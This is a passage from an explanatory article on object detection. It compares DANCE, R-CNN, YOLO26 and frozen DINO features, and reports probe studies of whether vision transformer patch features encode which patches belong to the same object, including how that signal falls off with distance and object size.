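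With an added stage that adjusts the boxes, DANCE reached 59.9. The version without that stage reached 63.5 when SAM also generated the proposals, 2.5 points below R-CNN with the same VGG-16 backbone. The comparison favors DANCE because it averages its predictions over 16 resized and mirrored copies of each test image, and because R-CNN was already more than a decade old.

On COCO, the best DANCE model scored 15.4 mAP, with 25.8 for large objects and 5.2 for small ones. The YOLO26 detectors, trained with boxes, score between 40.9 and 57.5. The difference in labels explains only part of this gap, because DANCE also uses an older backbone. The gap is much wider than on PASCAL VOC, as expected given COCO's crowded scenes and stricter overlap thresholds.

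DANCE also does better when it needs to find only one object. On the PASCAL VOC training images, at least one of its boxes for a class fitted an object of that class in 81.8% of the cases where the class was present. On the test images, its detection score, which also penalizes missed objects and false alarms, was 58.5, as shown in the table.

### Detection without classification training

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2019) tested whether detection depends on features learned from classification by training detectors on COCO from random weights. These detectors were no worse than ones pre-trained on ImageNet, provided that they trained for longer. This held even with a tenth of COCO's training images, but with only about a thousand images, the pre-trained detectors were clearly better.

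Classification is therefore a convenient but not essential source of features for detection, and it is valuable when labelled boxes are scarce, as they were for R-CNN. The result also makes a detector's success weaker evidence of what a classifier has learned, because a network can learn to detect objects from enough labelled boxes alone.

A network can also learn features from unlabeled images. DINO and its successors train a vision transformer to give consistent outputs for differently cropped or altered views of one image. Researchers often test such features by freezing the network and training only a detection head on top. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues reported about 66 mAP on COCO for a frozen DINOv3 model, which is higher than the largest YOLO26 model's score.

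A frozen network learns nothing from the boxes, so any information about the image that the head uses must already be in the features. But the head in that experiment was a transformer with about 100 million trainable weights, more than AlexNet has in total, and it was trained on many labelled boxes. It could learn how to combine patches into objects, where to place the edges of each box and how to avoid reporting the same object twice. The score shows that the features contain the necessary information in a form that a powerful head can use, but not how much of the detection the features do by themselves.

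In a similar experiment, R-CNN scored 46.2 mAP using unchanged ImageNet features and a much simpler head, with only one weighted sum per class. Selective search supplied the candidate boxes, and non-maximum suppression removed the duplicates. Both experiments relied on help from outside the network, though from different sources.

### Which patches belong together?

One could avoid detection heads altogether and ask whether the features encode the grouping that a detector needs. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether one can tell from the features of two image patches that they belong to the same object. Psychologists call this kind of grouping object binding. If x and y are the feature lists of two patches, their best probe computes

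P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constant b come from training on photographs with outlined objects, while the transformer stays frozen. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs.

| Network | Training | Best accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching views of unlabelled images | 90.2% |
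| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% |

The network trained on ImageNet labels made about 42% fewer errors than always giving the same answer would, and DINOv2-Large made 64% fewer. So learning to classify images produces some information about which patches belong together, even though the labels don't include it, but training without labels can produce more.

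The probe did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes, so for DINOv2 the signal reflects more than whether two patches share a class such as "dog". In a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

Li and colleagues also tested whether this information is useful. When they shuffled the part of the features that their probe reads among the patches of each image and retrained a segmentation head, its mean IoU for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced that part with its average over each true object, the mean IoU rose to 37.0%. They caution that this does not establish a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks, and they tried only segmentation.

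An accuracy of 90% may give too good an impression, because two random patches from one object usually lie close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the result depends on the distance d between the patches and found that it roughly follows

P(same object | d) = a × exp(−d/λ) + c

On COCO, with DINOv3, the probe's estimate of the probability that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so at that distance it wrongly rated the patches as slightly more likely to belong to different objects. The length scale λ was about 5.5 patches, though Singal warns that it varies with the probe and with how distances are grouped. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe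 and also in CLIP. Singal did not test a transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

On ADE20K, a dataset with outlined objects and parts, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of patch pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of 64 patches or more. With DINOv2's patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the third dog in the garden photograph would be in the largest group, since its box is about 14 patches wide and 11 high, although its head is only about four patches wide.

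Encouragingly for part detectors, the probe linked a part to its whole as often as it linked two patches within the whole, so a response on a dog's head can be linked to the body. Partly hidden objects also caused no extra difficulty when Singal compared objects of similar size.

The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two neighbouring objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this gap. Comparing the similarity of the patches' features gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Among small objects on COCO, the probe's gap grew to 27.8 points. A detector that relied on this signal alone could split a large dog's head from its hindquarters, or draw one box around the two dogs by the cushion.
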